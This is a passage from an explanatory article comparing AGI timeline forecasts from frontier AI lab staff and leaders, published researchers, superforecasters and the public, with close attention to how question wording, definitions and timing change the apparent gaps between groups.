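Outsiders have asked for something similar. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested that Redwood or the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, could write the survey they would like lab leaders to give their engineers and researchers. The commenter also reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had said on a podcast that a priority for the year was better data on how much AI speeds up the company's research.

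OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published a poll of their own staff comparable to Anthropic's, so claims about what lab staff expect are usually based on Anthropic's staff, who may not be typical. It would help if outsiders wrote the survey questions, because several labs could then use the same ones and show whether Anthropic's staff are typical.

The best-known earlier poll was at a much smaller company, the London AI safety start-up Conjecture, which asked its employees in April 2023 when AGI would arrive. Conjecture was not a frontier lab in the sense used here, but its staff were close to the same debates. Of the 23 people who took part, 18 gave a usable answer. They used the Metaculus definition of AGI, and each set a range of probabilities with a slider instead of naming a single year.

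Most of the answers clustered around 2030 or 2035. The dates by which respondents were 75% sure of AGI varied widely, from 2029 to 2300, with a median of 2039. The Metaculus forecast for the same question that month was 2031. The staff of a company that worried a great deal about AI arriving soon therefore gave dates close to those of Metaculus users, and some gave later ones.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The employees probably knew the Metaculus figure and may have shifted their answers towards it. Metaculus users are also not a sample of AI researchers. With only 18 answers, the median could have moved by years if two or three people had answered differently.

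A common objection to polls like this one is that they would give the same results whatever the truth about AI. Connor Leahy founded Conjecture in the belief that there was little time left, and a company like that attracts people who agree. If its staff would have said 2030 or 2035 whether AGI was near or far off, their answers aren't evidence of which is true. Early dates from the AI staff of a big company such as Meta, which hires for many reasons, would have been more surprising and so more informative.

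The objection is a good one against using the poll as evidence about AI, but the poll is still fine as evidence of what the staff believed, however they came to believe it. If people with early timelines choose to work at labs, that is part of the answer to whether lab staff have earlier timelines than other researchers.

### What lab leaders have forecast

Because staff polls are rare, writers often use the forecasts of lab leaders instead. Gizmodo collected several from late 2024 and early 2025, including Elon Musk's and Sam Altman's. The table adds Amodei's later forecast and two from podcast interviews with leaders of Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, spoke to Lex Fridman, and Shane Legg, one of its founders, spoke to Dwarkesh Patel.

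| Leader | Date of remark | Milestone | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | October 2023 | AGI: the kinds of mental task that people can typically do | By 2028 | 50% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | By the end of 2025 | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | By 2030 | "100%" |
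| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | By 2026 or 2027 | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early 2025 | AGI, with no definition | Before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 | "Probably" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | AGI: all the mental abilities that humans have | By 2030 | 50% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI more capable than everyone | In one to two years | "May" |

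Everyone in the table expected something remarkable by 2030, but their forecasts are hard to compare. Only Legg and Hassabis gave a probability that can be taken literally. Musk's "100%" would leave no chance of being wrong, so he presumably meant it for emphasis. Altman's "probably" suggests a chance above 50%, which would put his median year at 2028 or earlier. Amodei's "may" is compatible with almost any probability.

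Legg's forecast is the easiest to compare with those of published researchers because it gives a median year and dates from the same month as the 2023 ESPAI survey. Legg's median was 2028, while the researchers' combined forecast for HLMI was 2047. Part of this 19-year gap comes from the difference in milestones, since HLMI includes physical tasks and is harder to reach than the milestone Legg forecast. Even so, Legg's date would not have stood out among the researchers' individual answers, because many of them put their median year for HLMI at 2030 or earlier.

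A leader's forecast is much weaker evidence about staff than a poll is, partly because it comes from one person. Legg and Hassabis helped to found the same company, yet they gave medians two years apart. If Google DeepMind's employees disagree with one another even half as much as published researchers do, some will have a median year well before 2028 and others will say 2045. We can't tell from one person's forecast where the middle of that range is. Leaders are also not a random sample of staff, because people who think a technology will change the world within a few years are more likely than others to start a company to build it.

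Leaders also speak in public, usually because they want something to happen. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. Someone making that case to governments has more reason to talk about how soon dangerous systems could arrive than about the chance that they will take until the 2040s. Someone raising money from investors has a similar incentive. Both may be sincere and, like Ana, may be quoting the early end of an honest forecast.

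Employees answering an internal poll have less to gain from their answers than lab leaders have from public forecasts. Headlines don't quote an individual employee's answer, and each answer is one of hundreds, so it has little effect on the overall result. The answers could still be biased, because the employer runs the poll and may publish the results, and staff may own shares in the company.

Journalists also select for early, confident dates, which make better stories. Gizmodo did include two doubters. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. Neither remark contains a date. Suleyman's implies a late timeline if he thinks superintelligence is unreachable, but not if he thinks reaching it would be a mistake. Most collections of leaders'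 forecasts leave such people out because they gave no year to record.

At Anthropic, one leader's forecast can be roughly compared with the staff's. Amodei forecast in January 2026 that AI would surpass everyone by 2027 or 2028. Employees who thought this likely should have told the pollsters in August that AI would be able to do nearly all of their work by 2030. Their average answer was 75% of their work hours. Just over half, or perhaps somewhat more, said at least 80%, so a large minority gave a lower figure.

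The simplest explanation for that minority's answers is that many of them expect slower progress than Amodei, their chief executive, has described. Some may still agree with him, since he only said "may" and they may have been thinking of duties that require a human being, such as meeting customers or taking legal responsibility for a decision. Almost all of the staff think AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but a good number of them also think that a fifth or more of their own job will still be beyond it.

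## Comparing groups that answered the same question

Nobody seems to have asked frontier lab staff and published researchers the same timeline question at the same time and reported their answers separately. The closest substitutes are surveys that group experts by profession or by the meetings they attend. The expert groups mostly differ by a few years or a few percentage points, far less than the twenty years between Amodei and the published researchers. But these surveys combine lab staff with many other people, so the gap between lab staff and other researchers could be larger.

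### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom made the earliest comparison of this kind in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | People who answered | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
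| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

People at the AGI conferences gave a median year ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did. Their 10% years were only two years apart, so the two groups disagreed more about when such machines would probably arrive than about how soon they might. Members of the Greek association gave the earliest 10% year and the latest 90% year, though 26 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

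Hardly any companies were trying to build AGI in 2012, so the people who went to conferences about it were probably the closest equivalent to today's lab staff. Like the people Gruetzemacher and colleagues met at a conference on human-level AI, they had chosen the subject, perhaps because they thought it was urgent. Ten years is a reasonable early estimate of how far such people's forecasts differ from the wider field's, but it is rough because only 29 of the most-cited authors replied.

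The median year for all 170 respondents was 2040, the same as for the 72 from the AGI conferences. If more of the most-cited authors had replied, the overall median could have been several years later.

### Employers in ESPAI

ESPAI has far more respondents, but no published analysis of it seems to give a separate HLMI date for lab staff. The split between academia and industry is a poor substitute. If a fifth of the industry respondents worked at frontier labs and expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, while the rest expected it at the same time as academics, the industry average would be only two years sooner.

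A proper split between lab staff and other researchers would leave a small group of lab staff. If they made up 5% of the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI in 2023, there would be about 86 of them, with about 43 answering each form of the question. That would be enough to detect a twenty-year gap, but probably not one of three or four years. Researchers normally print their affiliations on their papers, so AI Impacts could try this split if it can still link answers to the people it invited.

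### How LEAP chooses its experts

LEAP comes closer, because the Forecasting Research Institute set out to recruit people from frontier labs. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute wanted the kinds of experts policymakers would consult. It looked for computer scientists among the most-cited researchers in AI and people who had written top-rated conference papers. For the industry group, it invited people who had worked on leading models or for AI companies that had raised a lot of money.

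The institute then sorted people by current employer, regardless of which list their name came from. A scientist found through a famous paper counts as industry if they now work at a lab. This keeps most lab scientists out of the computer science group, which makes the two groups easier to compare.

| Category | People in the first three waves | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
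| Industry professionals | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Most work for think tanks and research groups such as Brookings and RAND |

Experts can earn $2,000 a year for answering every survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The prizes give people a reason to think hard about a question that will have an answer next year, but probably less reason to think hard about a question on AGI in 2050.

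People from leading AI labs made up 18% of those on the institute's original list but only 8% of those who replied. The institute therefore gave their answers extra weight, which raised their share to 16%, and made similar adjustments for age, experience and other traits. The overall results hardly changed, but this is only weak evidence that lab staff agree with the rest. If lab staff gave some event a probability 30 percentage points higher than everyone else did, raising their share from 8% to 16% would increase the average by only 2.4 points.

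### The dates that LEAP's groups gave

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. If most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both groups gave that condition an 80% chance, so it can't explain the three-year difference. On the same condition, the experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

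In two other LEAP questions, respondents forecast dates. One was when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. The other was when three companies with at most five full-time employees will each be worth $10 billion. This second question is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers a survey from late 2025.

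| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not in the summary |
| Eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Three tiny companies worth $10 billion each | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

The public gave the latest date for the software tasks and the earliest for the tiny companies. A group may expect one milestone sooner than another group does but a different milestone later, so a gap on a single question is weak evidence that one group is more optimistic about AI overall.

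These gaps can also change quickly. The institute twice asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them more than halved in nine months. Over the same period, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

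### Industry and computer science within LEAP

The institute's summary of the AGI question gives one median year for all the experts, without separate figures for industry and computer science. The broadest comparison of the categories comes from the first three waves, in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* covers 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly means faster progress, such as AI's score on a mathematics test or the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. The institute compared all six pairs of the four categories on each forecast, for a total of 408 comparisons.

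Only 32 of the comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the professions largely predict similar futures, and that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than others. It also warned that small groups make differences harder to detect.

If two groups don't differ, a person drawn at random from one is as likely to forecast faster progress as a person drawn from the other. When the institute compared experts with the public, the expert forecast faster progress in about 58% of such pairs on average. The second wave of LEAP had 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists. With groups of that size, one side has to forecast faster progress in about 60% of pairs for the difference to be statistically significant. A gap as large as the one between experts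 and the public would therefore reach significance only about one time in three.

Any single comparison is weak evidence, but the total number of significant differences is more informative. Of the 408 comparisons, 204 had industry on one side. If industry differed from each of the other categories as much as experts differ from the public, about a third of those 204, or nearly 70, should have been significant. Only 32 of all 408 were, so the industry group as a whole probably doesn't consistently expect progress to be that much faster than the other groups do.

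A difference between lab staff and the computer scientists would be harder to detect, because lab staff are a minority of the industry group. Suppose the 20 people from the five leading companies are the lab staff, and everyone else in industry thinks exactly like the computer scientists. Lab staff would have to win about 80% of their draws to lift the whole industry group to 58%. If they won 65%, a substantial difference, the industry group would win only 54%, and the institute would probably have missed it.

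Many of the 68 forecasts were also only loosely related to when AGI will arrive, such as those about AI's electricity use, investment in AI companies and the number of people who use AI for companionship. A lab engineer could expect AGI by 2030 without having unusual views on any of these.

### The chance of rapid progress by 2030

A second study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), recruited AI company employees separately from other experts. It surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

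Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. An ability counts even if no one has adopted it, but only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

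Each respondent then divided 100% among the scenarios according to how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each one the best match in 2030. The table gives the average answers.

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company employees and policy researchers | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
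| Public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The four groups gave rapid progress probabilities within six percentage points of one another, and the public's was the highest. The differences within each group are larger. For example, a quarter of the economists gave rapid progress about 7% or less, and another quarter 20% or more.

Karger and colleagues combined the company employees with the policy researchers, but the combined average still limits how high the employees' own average could be. If the policy researchers gave rapid progress a 14% chance, as the economists did, the employees must have averaged about 18%. Even if every policy researcher had said 0%, the employees' average could have been at most 31%. So the 27 employees did not, on average, think rapid progress by 2030 was likely. Hassabis, by comparison, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, but his forecast covered only mental abilities,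 while the rapid scenario includes capable robots.

Not all of the 27 employees worked at frontier labs. Karger and colleagues recruited from the companies behind the leading models and from the AI start-ups that had raised the most money, some of which build tools on top of other companies' models. If a third of the 27 worked at frontier labs, the group would include nine lab staff.

### The same scenarios in front of LEAP's panel

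Karger and colleagues also compared their results with a shorter version of the survey, which LEAP's panel took in February and early March 2026. It shows most clearly how computer scientists differ from people in industry, although the industry professionals again share a row with policy researchers. These are the median weights each group put on rapid progress.

| Group | LEAP | Karger and colleagues |
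|---|---|---|
| Industry professionals and policy researchers | 23% (126 people) | 15% (52 people) |
| Computer scientists | 15% (51 people) | Not surveyed |
| Economists | 20% (54 people) | 10% (69 people) |
| Superforecasters | 15% (55 people) | 10% (38 people) |
| Public | 20% (706 people) | 19% (401 people) |

In LEAP, the industry and policy group put eight points more weight on rapid progress than the computer scientists did, as one would expect if lab staff expect advanced AI sooner. The rest of the distribution differs less, by two points at the lower quartile and five at the upper, so the typical difference is probably nearer five points than eight. Karger and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. Judging by the spread of the answers, five points is close to the smallest difference that a test could reliably distinguish from chance with groups of 51 and 126 people.

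The computer scientists thought rapid progress was less likely than the other two groups did, but they were not skeptical about AI in general. Their median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 under the rapid scenario was 5% a year, compared with 4% for the industry and policy group and 3% for the economists.

In their main survey, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they differed on how soon it would arrive. This is another reason a gap in growth forecasts is a poor guide to a gap in timelines. Even assuming rapid progress, the company employees and policy researchers gave a median forecast of 3.7% annual growth in the second half of this decade, far below the 17.1% that Sacher and colleagues' model produced from the answers of Anthropic's staff.

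The table also shows a difference between the two surveys. Economists' forecast for rapid progress was 20% in LEAP and 10% in the other survey, a bigger gap than between any two kinds of expert within either survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that the mix of people or the timing could be responsible. Timing seems less likely, because the surveys overlapped and LEAP's median expert had already said 20% in summer 2025. The remaining explanations are the choice of economists and small differences in how the question was asked. Comparing LEAP's 23% for industry with the other survey's 10% for economists would give a gap of 13 points, whereas the gap between industry and economists within LEAP was three points.

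### How much of the disagreement lies between groups

Experts' forecasts vary for two reasons. Each person is unsure, and different people expect different things. The Forecasting Research Institute measured both by turning each expert's answers into a full range of probabilities, pooling the ranges and splitting the variance of the result:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

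Across the questions in the first three waves where experts could express uncertainty, each expert's own uncertainty (the first term) made up 49% of the total, and disagreement between experts (the second term) made up 51%.

A gap between professions can only be part of the disagreement between people, and it may be a small part. In an invented example, two groups of equal size have average forecasts for some milestone that are ten years apart, and the individual forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 20 years. The variance between the two group averages is 5² = 25, because each average is five years from the overall mean. The variance within the groups is 20² = 400. The gap therefore explains 25/425, or about 6%, of the disagreement between people. If that disagreement is half of all the variation, the gap explains about 3% of the total.

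A ten-year gap between groups could be real and still be a poor guide to what a particular lab employee thinks, because individuals differ so much. In LEAP's written comments, one expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", and another described it as essentially AGI, with a median year of 2030.

If a person's profession explains so little, their beliefs about AI may explain some of the rest. Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. The survey was mainly about risk, so it doesn't show that the two camps have different timelines, but it does suggest grouping respondents by their beliefs about AI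 as well as by employer.

### The raw gap beside the same-question gaps

Some of these gaps are in years and others in percentage points. We can roughly convert between them with the simple curve used earlier for Ben and Chloe. On that curve, someone who gives a milestone a 15% chance within five years has a median about 21 years away, and someone who gives it 23% has a median about 13 years away. An eight-point gap over five years can therefore correspond to about eight years in the median, though other curves would give different figures.

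| Groups | What they forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and ESPAI's respondents | Two different milestones, on different dates | About 20 years (raw gap) |
| AGI conference attendees and most-cited authors | Machines that can do most professions | 10 years |
| LEAP's industry and policy group and its computer scientists | Rapid progress by 2030 | 8 points, or very roughly 8 years |
| Karger and colleagues' company and policy group and their economists | Rapid progress by 2030 | 2 points, or very roughly 3 years |
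| LEAP's superforecasters and experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 3 years |
| Anthropic's staff and US adults | A Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 52 points |

Among experts who answered the same question, every gap in the table is at most about half the raw gap. The last row differs from the others, and it is also the only row in which everyone in one group works at a frontier lab.

That row can be compared with the others indirectly, through the public. If you draw one Anthropic employee and one US adult at random, the employee is 52 percentage points more likely than the adult to be the only one who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The equivalent figure for LEAP's experts and the public, averaged over many forecasts, is 16 points. If Anthropic's staff are that much further from the public than LEAP's experts are, they probably expect faster progress than LEAP's experts too.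 The two surveys used different questions and different samples of the public, so this is suggestive at best, and it doesn't show how large the gap is in years.

The Forecasting Research Institute could test more directly whether lab staff expect advanced AI sooner, because its panel includes both frontier lab employees and academic computer scientists. Twenty lab employees are too few to measure a three-year gap, but if they expected AGI twenty years sooner than the computer scientists, their answers would probably show it.

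## Correcting for wording, definition and date

Two groups that agree can look decades apart if they answer different questions. The clearest evidence comes from ESPAI, which randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question. The people who got each version should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come mostly from the question.

### Every task or every occupation

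HLMI covers every task, and FAOL covers every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, or perhaps one very complicated task, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but in every round of the survey, researchers have forecast that it will arrive later.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year for HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
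| 10% year for FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% year for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% year for FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% years | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

Respondents asked about HLMI in 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski calculates that those asked about FAOL gave it a 20% chance by 2051.

The figure of 2116 is also less reliable than it looks. Half of the FAOL group answered questions about the next 10, 20 and 50 years, so the part of their curves after 2073 is extrapolation. Adamczewski also found that for 2080 and 2100, many respondents' FAOL curves are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%, so the average describes few of them. It may be safer to read 2116 as "not in the foreseeable future" than as a specific date.

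Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI group read the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL group first forecast the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). In the January 2024 preprint, they also suggested that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may think about when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore this.

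The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap. It could explain the whole gap only if respondents saw a roughly 60% chance that some disaster would delay automation until after 2051, which would lower a forecast of just over 50% to 20%. The FAOL group also never saw the instruction, so they had no reason to notice that it was missing.

The FAOL group's late dates don't seem to come from doubts about robots' ability to do physical work, although that is a more natural explanation and three of the four occupations on the list require such work. The organizers also asked this group to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common kind of answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. People who put FAOL late because they doubted robots' physical skills would have named jobs such as plumbing.

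The answers fit better with the idea that thinking about a whole job makes people notice how much it involves. A "task" sounds like something with clear instructions and an end, while a job includes deciding what needs doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong. AI researchers know their own work best, which may be why so many of them expect jobs like theirs to last. This is a guess, and a good test would be to ask the same people both questions and have them explain any difference in their answers.

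Choosing to cite only one of the two dates can change the gap between labs and researchers by 69 years. Most writers choose HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The combined median of 2073 avoids this choice but averages two contradictory answers, so quoting both dates is more honest.

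### Naming the year or naming the probability

The form of the question has a smaller effect, but the effect appears for every type of milestone in the survey. In 2023, asking for the probability of HLMI by a given year, instead of the year it would arrive, doubled the expected wait from 17 years to 34. It also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

The raw answers about retail salespeople show how strong the effect can be. In the fixed-year half, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probability half, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year as their 50% point, so the median view from the fixed-year half would have been among the most cautious there.

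One possible reason is that people treat the numbers in a question as hints. Someone who reads "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may take that as the normal range and spread their probability across it, while someone with an empty box to fill may start from a small number. If so, the choice of years also affects the answers. The HLMI question stops at 40 years and the others at 50. Grace and colleagues say this difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey and stayed for consistency. It can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the gap is also large among the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities. Their median answers for the 50% point were 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

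The gap between researchers and lab leaders depends on the form of the question. Shane Legg's median for AGI was 2028, 19 years before the researchers' combined date for HLMI of 2047. The gap is 12 years using the date from the fixed-probability half (2040) and 29 years using the date from the fixed-year half (2057). Legg gave his date in an interview rather than a questionnaire, so it isn't obvious which half makes the fairer comparison.

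### Percentages or odds

The largest wording effect in this literature is in forecasts of human extinction. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a sample of American college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

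The follow-up differed in both its examples and its format, so either or both could have caused the effect. In a comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it was probably weaker among experts, who already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Grace adds that the effect has only been observed once, and that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%.

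Asking for odds instead of percentages probably doesn't affect median years, since "50%" and "1 in 2" are equally easy to understand. It is more likely to distort small probabilities, such as a skeptic's estimate of the chance of AGI within two years. If one group answers "2%" and another answers "1 in 5,000", they may differ only because the first was asked for a percentage and the second for odds.

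### Predicting AI or predicting the panel

A dispute about LEAP concerned a question that respondents could easily misread. In summer 2025, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress as the best-matching scenario in 2030. The institute's report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a poll predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may well be 90%. To see how the two are related here, let p be someone's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share they expect to choose it anyway if it isn't. The share they should predict is

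s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a panelist named Dana thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening. She expects 90% of the panel to recognize it if it happens, and 15% to think it happened even if it didn't. She should then predict that 30% of the panel will think it happened (0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 15%), which is 1.5 times the probability she gives it.

Working backwards from the published 23% gives very different results, depending on how reliable the experts thought the panel would be.

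| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind a prediction of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Even this assumes that people did the calculation. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, so Dana's best answer is the 30% she worked out, but under absolute error it would be 15%. Few people would think about this in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to giving a plain probability instead.

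The institute asked respondents to predict what a panel would say because it wants to pay people for accuracy, and nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone decides whether it happened. The question also gets useful information from respondents who will call any future rapid but can still predict what others will say. Critics replied that the institute could have asked for both the respondent's own probability and a prediction about the panel. Asking for both seems better, even though it makes the survey longer.

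The institute corrected the wording of both the report and the post after readers pointed out the problem, but the answers may still be a mixture of probabilities and predicted shares.

Readers also complained that the slow scenario already involves a lot of progress and that respondents had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers any slower future, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Respondents can therefore give different answers about 2030 because they disagree about what AI can do today.

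These problems affect comparisons between groups less than they affect the 23% figure. If industry professionals and computer scientists read the question the same way and trust the panel equally, the group that predicts a larger share for "rapid" also thinks rapid progress is more likely. The size of the gap still needs adjusting. If both groups expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 10% to choose it when it isn't, an eight-point gap in their predicted shares means a ten-point gap in their probabilities.

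### Two definitions of AGI in one post

The Forecasting Research Institute's post about LEAP's April and May 2026 survey defines AGI one way in its main text and another way in a footnote.

| | Main text | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Level to beat | A 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard | The top human performance |
| Range of work | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The vast majority of non-physical work tasks |
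| Cost | At most five times the cost of human labor | No limit |

Neither definition is clearly stricter. Beating the best lawyer in the world is harder than beating a very good one. But a system could satisfy the footnote and fail the main text if it was superb at most office work but very bad at air traffic control, for example, or if it was very expensive to run. The experts' median year of 2050 could therefore be too early or too late under the other definition.

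The post doesn't explain why the definitions in its main text and footnote differ. The panel probably answered the main-text version, which is much more detailed and reads like a survey question, while the footnote reads like a summary. Anyone who quotes 2050 should give the main-text definition, and check it against the questionnaire if the exact threshold matters.

A change of definition can also distort a trend. AI Impacts warns in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Baobao Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions for their 2019 survey, including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The 2019 survey asked about a slightly easier milestone, which may be why researchers' median year barely changes across the three surveys. With the stricter definition, the 2019 median might have been later than 2060, and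 the forecast would have moved later in 2019 and then earlier in 2022.

### Working out the gap from "2027"

When the leader of a frontier lab says "2027", as Amodei did at Davos, subtracting that year from other experts' forecasts gives three different estimates of the gap between them.

| Forecast to compare with 2027 | Who gave it | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2047, for HLMI | Published researchers, October 2023 | 20 years |
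| 2050, for AGI if it comes before 2100 | LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | 23 years |
| 2116, for FAOL | Published researchers, October 2023 | 89 years |

The 20-year and 89-year gaps come from the same survey, so at least 69 of the 89 years result from the choice of question.

All three dates are 50% years, so they suit the comparison only if 2027 was Amodei's median. If he meant the earliest year he took seriously, the researchers' 10% years are a better match, and the gaps shrink to zero for HLMI and ten years for FAOL. The true gaps are probably somewhere in between, because Amodei seemed to give 2027 more than a 10% chance.

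The dates of the forecasts also matter, because Amodei spoke 15 months after the 2023 survey. The researchers' HLMI median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If it had moved another 13 years earlier by the time he spoke, the gap from a median of 2027 would have been seven years instead of 20.

Amodei's milestone was also easier than HLMI, so some of the gap would remain even if he and the researchers agreed completely. It would be wrong to subtract a separate estimate for each of these differences from the 20 years, because the effects overlap. The researchers' date may have moved partly because they changed their minds about the last few, hardest tasks. The comparison supports only a range for HLMI, from no gap to about 20 years.

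### Removing the condition from LEAP's median

LEAP's figure of 2050 needs a different correction because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% removes the condition and widens the gap.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Calculation | Chance by then, with no condition |
|---|---|---|---|
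| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 0.80 × 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. Since 50% is halfway between 40% and 60%, a straight line between the two points gives

2050 + 15 × (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 2057.5

so the unconditional median is near 2057. The gap from a median of 2027 is then about 30 years instead of 23.

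The correction grows quickly as the estimated chance of AGI before 2100 falls. If the experts had put that chance at only 60%, with the same conditional dates, the same method would give an unconditional median near 2077. If they had put it below 50%, the unconditional median would not fall before 2100.

The straight line introduces a small error. The experts' probability rises more slowly in later decades, so a smooth curve would probably cross 50% slightly before mid-2057.

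A more serious problem is that the 80% and the three years are medians of separate sets of answers. The median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another, and multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. An example with three invented panelists shows why.

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
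|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Farah | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Goran | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% by 2050, as in the LEAP calculation, but the median panelist's real answer is 50%, so this group's unconditional median year would be 2050, not 2057. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give a year that is too early instead. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's own answers and then taking the median.

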